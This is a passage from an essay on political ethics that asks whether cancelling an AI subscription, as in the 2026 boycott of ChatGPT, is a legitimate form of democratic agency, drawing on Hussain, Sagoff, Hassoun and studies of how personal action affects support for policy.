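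He concluded that markets leave individuals freer, but that people will still prefer to vote when their separate purchases lead to results many of them dislike. A trader who puts up a billboard because competitors have them may vote to ban all billboards. The AI executives who asked for binding rules while continuing to compete were in much the same position.

### Unequal money and absent victims

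Only about one American consumer in twenty pays for an AI assistant, and people with high incomes are more likely to. If purchases are votes, then most people don't get to vote. Defenders of this comparison can point out that people of higher social and economic status also participate more in ordinary politics, a finding from political science that Vieites et al. (2026) note in a study of boycotts and social class. But each vote counts equally whatever the voter's income, whereas a poor customer who joins a boycott withholds less money than a rich one.

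In *Luxury not all can afford*, a contributor to Boston Review thinks cost is a harder barrier to ethical shopping to overcome than people's tendency to overrate their own virtue. Switching between Claude and ChatGPT costs nothing extra, but a person who cannot afford either has no subscription to cancel.

The people with most at stake may not be customers. A woman whose photograph Grok sexualised without her consent could not punish xAI by cancelling if she had never subscribed. Subscribers could cancel on her behalf, but they would decide whether her injury mattered enough, and she could not make them do it. Grok's audience grew while victims were complaining about such images.

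National elections also leave out affected people. A student in Nairobi who uses ChatGPT cannot vote for the Californian legislators who regulate OpenAI, but she can cancel her subscription if she has one. Like the colonists, she has some influence as a customer despite having no vote. This is the strongest case for the argument's conclusion, but it covers only foreigners who are customers, while the first premise concerned everyone the industry affects.

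### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff objected to treating purchases as evidence of what people think society should do. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have enjoyed skiing there, but nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort. Sagoff explains this by distinguishing their preferences as consumers from their judgements as citizens. In his account, what people will pay shows how strongly they want something for themselves, but their judgements about what is right for the community should be assessed by the reasons behind them.

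If Sagoff is right, someone can keep paying for ChatGPT because it is the best tool for their work and also support a law that would delay its next version. Their 20 dollars a month would be poor evidence that they oppose the law. Californians who bought eggs from caged hens and voted to ban such eggs behaved this way.

Political consumers reply that they apply their judgements when they shop. Many people clearly do, as the sales of fair-trade coffee show. But markets do not require this, and participants in the Swiss laboratory experiment cared less about outsiders when they were trading. A payment also does not record the buyer's reason for making it. Sagoff's objection therefore does not refute the third premise for customers who choose on principle and explain why, but it does show that public opinion about AI cannot be inferred from market shares.

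### Consumers as vigilantes

Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether, if customers may press a company to treat animals better, they may also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill, or Walmart to drop books that offend them. Supporters of each campaign use the same method and believe they are improving society.

In a 2012 article, the philosopher Waheed Hussain criticised consumers who use their bargaining power to change how others behave. He had no objection to people who shop for price and quality, or who avoid a product only so that they aren't complicit in wrongdoing. Hassoun explains in *Consumption and Social Change* that Hussain thought using bargaining power this way could violate several values that justify a liberal democracy. The richest and best-organised buyers could restrict other people's basic liberties, avoid their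 duty to deliberate with fellow citizens, and have more influence than their equals. The state's laws also create and protect market power, so people who use it to reshape society owe the public a justification. Bringing political disputes into everyday trade also erodes trust.

Hussain thought such campaigns could be acceptable, but he wanted them to act as an informal first stage of lawmaking and set six conditions for them. The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT would have met only some of these conditions.

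| Hussain's condition | The boycott of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| It deprives nobody of basic liberties | Arguable, since it partly punished a legal political donation |
| It serves a reasonable idea of the common good | Yes, at least on mass surveillance |
| Formal democratic politics has not already addressed the issue | Partly, since laws on surveillance exist but leave gaps |
| A representative and deliberative process guides it | No, since nobody chose the organisers to speak for others |
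| It produces standards and arguments for future laws | Partly, such as limits on using data bought from brokers |
| It raises awareness and, if necessary, seeks legislation | Partly, since it raised awareness but mainly asked people to cancel |

Someone who moved to Claude that weekend for its programming skills would not have had to meet any of these conditions. In *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, Fink and Schubert find this absurd, because a boycotter who violates Hussain's conditions could stop doing wrong by ceasing to care about anyone else and shopping purely for value. They also point out that motives are a poor guide to effects, since one person's boycott may change nothing, while ordinary shopping for price and quality has created new industries and even new towns.

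Fink and Schubert also accuse Hussain of contradicting himself, because he holds that practices which change society must meet democratic conditions but exempts shopping based on price and quality, which changes society enormously. This charge is weaker, because a rule can have an exception without being contradictory, and Hussain gave a reason for his. He thought that ordinary shopping makes so many people better off that it justifies a departure from democratic ideals. It is harder to say whether a boycott that prevented great harm would deserve an exception too.

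Hussain made an exception for cases of grave injustice, when citizens need not give priority to formal politics. People who believe that AI developers are endangering everyone could try to invoke it. But the exception would then favour those who are most alarmed, and experts disagree about how serious the danger is.

In *Ethical Consumerism*, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they call market vigilantism, and treat buying as a way of trying to change the world, like activism, volunteering and donations. A wealthy person doesn't have to consult anyone before giving $1 million to a group that campaigns against OpenAI, so it seems odd for Hussain to require a representative process before a student withholds $20 from the company.

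A critic can also share Hussain's concern for democracy but define democracy more broadly. Citizens also govern themselves by arguing over informal norms, such as what a decent company should refuse to sell, and a boycott can be part of that argument. On this view, the posts and articles that explained the gaps in OpenAI's contract were democratic activity, whether or not anyone drafted a bill.

Hassoun allows consumers more than Hussain does. She argues that if institutions are just, people may buy what they like within the rules. If institutions are unjust, people may use purchases to bring about change that is really for the better, within moral limits and without going through a democratic procedure. Her example is old forest, which loggers could cut down while governments are still debating how to protect it. Her condition is difficult for AI customers to meet because the change must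 actually be good, even if they sincerely believe it is. Her argument would not justify rewarding a developer for a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

Much of Hussain's worry also depends on whose decision a boycott bypasses. The law usually lets OpenAI's managers decide how long to test a model, so customers who press for longer tests are challenging a private decision rather than a legislature's. The Pentagon dispute was a harder case because the elected government wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes and customers rewarded a company for refusing. They did not overrule the government, which found another supplier, but a much larger boycott could have given a few million customers influence over military policy.

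Hussain's rule for when consumers may punish foreign companies seems too strict for AI. He held that British shoppers may punish a company in the Philippines for breaking Philippine or international labour standards, but not for falling short of British ones. A German subscriber could therefore penalise OpenAI for breaking a Californian law, but not for failing to meet a stricter German standard, even if the product was used in Germany. The rule would stop foreigners from using their purchases to influence decisions they have no vote on.

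Valentin (2018) considers boycotts legitimate and suggests that campaigners be proportionate and transparent. QuitGPT would not be transparent if it presented people who had only shared a post as people who had cancelled. A boycott of all generative AI until the whole industry improves may be disproportionate, because it also penalises careful developers.

### Does buying take the place of politics?

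Even a legitimate boycott could do harm if it made people feel they had done their part. Michael Maniates argues in *Individualization* that treating environmental problems as a matter of personal responsibility leaves little room to think about institutions and power. The information-systems researcher Raffaele Ciriello similarly argues in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* that the QuitGPT campaign shifts blame from institutions to individuals when every large rival has its own record of harm. He would rather break up monopolies and build publicly governed AI systems.

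Nobody has tested this on AI users, but there are many experiments on climate change. The best-known is in Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government had asked people to save electricity. Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and asked a random half to mark on a checklist which energy-saving actions they had taken. People who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax than those who didn't, according to Kubota's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017).

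Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A list with a single, very easy action had no effect. Participants seem to have concluded that individuals were making enough progress without the government.

Castro Santa, Drews and van den Bergh (2024), in *Behavioral spillovers from green purchases*, studied a situation closer to a customer's. They had 1,985 Americans buy goods in an artificial online shop that sold either green or conventional products. Those who had bought green products then chose more green products but supported climate policy less. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which a message about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in farming.

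Other experiments found little or no displacement. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked Americans about a carbon tax, which was described to some as costing households about 60 dollars a month and to others as a cost to industry. Some participants first checked off their green habits on a list, some also wrote about how those habits reflected their values, and the rest did neither. Completing the checklist alone reduced support for the tax only when it was described as a cost to households. Support rose among participants who also connected their habits to their values.

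In three American surveys covered by the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, reminders of past actions made people feel they had done more, but did not make them less willing to act collectively. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, had some of 125 volunteers take up a new green habit for three weeks. Those who did became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, though their support for policies hardly changed. With so few people, the result is suggestive at most.

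Surveys of real consumers give more hopeful results. Willis and Schor (2012), in *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?*, analysed a 2004 national survey and their own survey of about 2,200 conscious consumers. People who shopped with a conscience were also more politically active, even after adjusting for their past involvement. But something else may cause both. Copeland and Boulianne's *Political consumerism* combined 66 studies and found that people who buy politically tend to be more educated, more interested in politics and more likely to belong to organisations, so they might have been active anyway. *Clarifying the Relationship Between Political Consumerism and Political Persuasion Over Time*, which interviewed the same Americans twice, gives somewhat better evidence of cause. It found that political buying led people to try to persuade others.

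Both sets of findings can be true. Political shoppers may be more politically active than other people and still become slightly less supportive of a law just after thinking about their own good deeds. If 600 out of 1,000 boycotters supported an AI safety law and reminding them of their good deeds cut that number by 13 per cent, 522 would still support it, which could easily be a larger share than in the general population.

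Displacement is probably a smaller danger for AI than for climate policy. Lawmakers can present safety tests and audits as costs to developers, and Sparkman and colleagues found no harm under that framing. Switching assistants is also a single easy act, like the one-item checklist that had no effect in Japan. The risk would grow if campaigns told people that cancelling was enough. Campaigns could reduce it by asking each person who cancels to also write to a legislator, and by linking both acts to the same principle.

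### What an informed choice requires

The third premise applies only to informed purchases. *Market Processes and the Ethics of Consumption* raises the question of whether consumers are to blame for not knowing how their goods are made. Blame seems to depend on how hard it is to find out. A subscriber who ignores a front-page story about a developer has less excuse than one who has not noticed that a test is missing from a 200-page system card.

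Buchanan thought people generally know more about what they buy than about what they vote on, partly because they buy more often than they vote. That holds for an assistant's speed and style, but buyers are no better able than voters to judge precautions against catastrophe. Voters can at least rely on parties and candidates whose views they broadly know, while AI buyers have only a few rough safety ratings.

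A modest standard for an informed choice would be that buyers know what the company did, have checked it with a source other than a competitor or the campaign, and know whether the alternative does the same. Requiring expert knowledge would be unreasonable for every 20-dollar decision that a person can reverse next month. Some people who left ChatGPT for Claude to avoid military AI would have failed on the last point, because Claude was already in military use. Their purchase expressed a sincere judgement but rewarded a company they had the same reason to avoid. Someone who switched because Anthropic had held out for limits on surveillance would have passed.

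### Choices that change nothing

A customer may want to cancel even if they expect it to have no effect. According to the threshold argument, there is a small chance that their cancellation will change a developer's decision, but there are also reasons to cancel that do not depend on that chance.

Choosing a product can show other people where the buyer stands. Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Unethical consumption and obligations to signal* (2015) that someone who wants to end unjust labour practices should begin by signalling their commitment to others, so that they can eventually act together. Buying only ethically produced goods is a reliable signal because it takes a sacrifice that people who did not care would not make. By that standard, moving from one 20-dollar assistant to another may take too little sacrifice to prove much. A programmer who gives up the better tool for six months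 sends a stronger signal. Either way, other people have to hear about the choice, since friends rarely see which assistant a person uses.

Other people want to avoid taking part in a wrong. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that a person can share responsibility for what a group does by intentionally participating in it, even if the group would have done the same without them. Lawford-Smith prefers an account by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who distinguish several ways of being complicit. She argues that consumers of unjustly made goods are complicit in at least two of these ways.

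A Plus subscriber pays OpenAI 240 dollars a year, about one part in 208 million of the company's annualised revenue, which was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November 2026. Such a small contribution does not rule out complicity, since a person who signs a petition for an unjust law does not escape blame because a million others signed. The subscriber is less clearly complicit than the signatory, because they pay for help with their work and may oppose the company's decision. The case for complicity is stronger if they know about the decision, think it seriously wrong and could easily do without the product.

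Refusal on these grounds also avoids Hussain's objection, since he exempted people who only want to avoid complicity. But it is then hard to describe as democratic agency, because the person is no longer trying to influence what the industry does. They may not switch to a rival either, since someone who thinks it wrong to fund the race to build more powerful models has the same reason to cancel Claude as ChatGPT.
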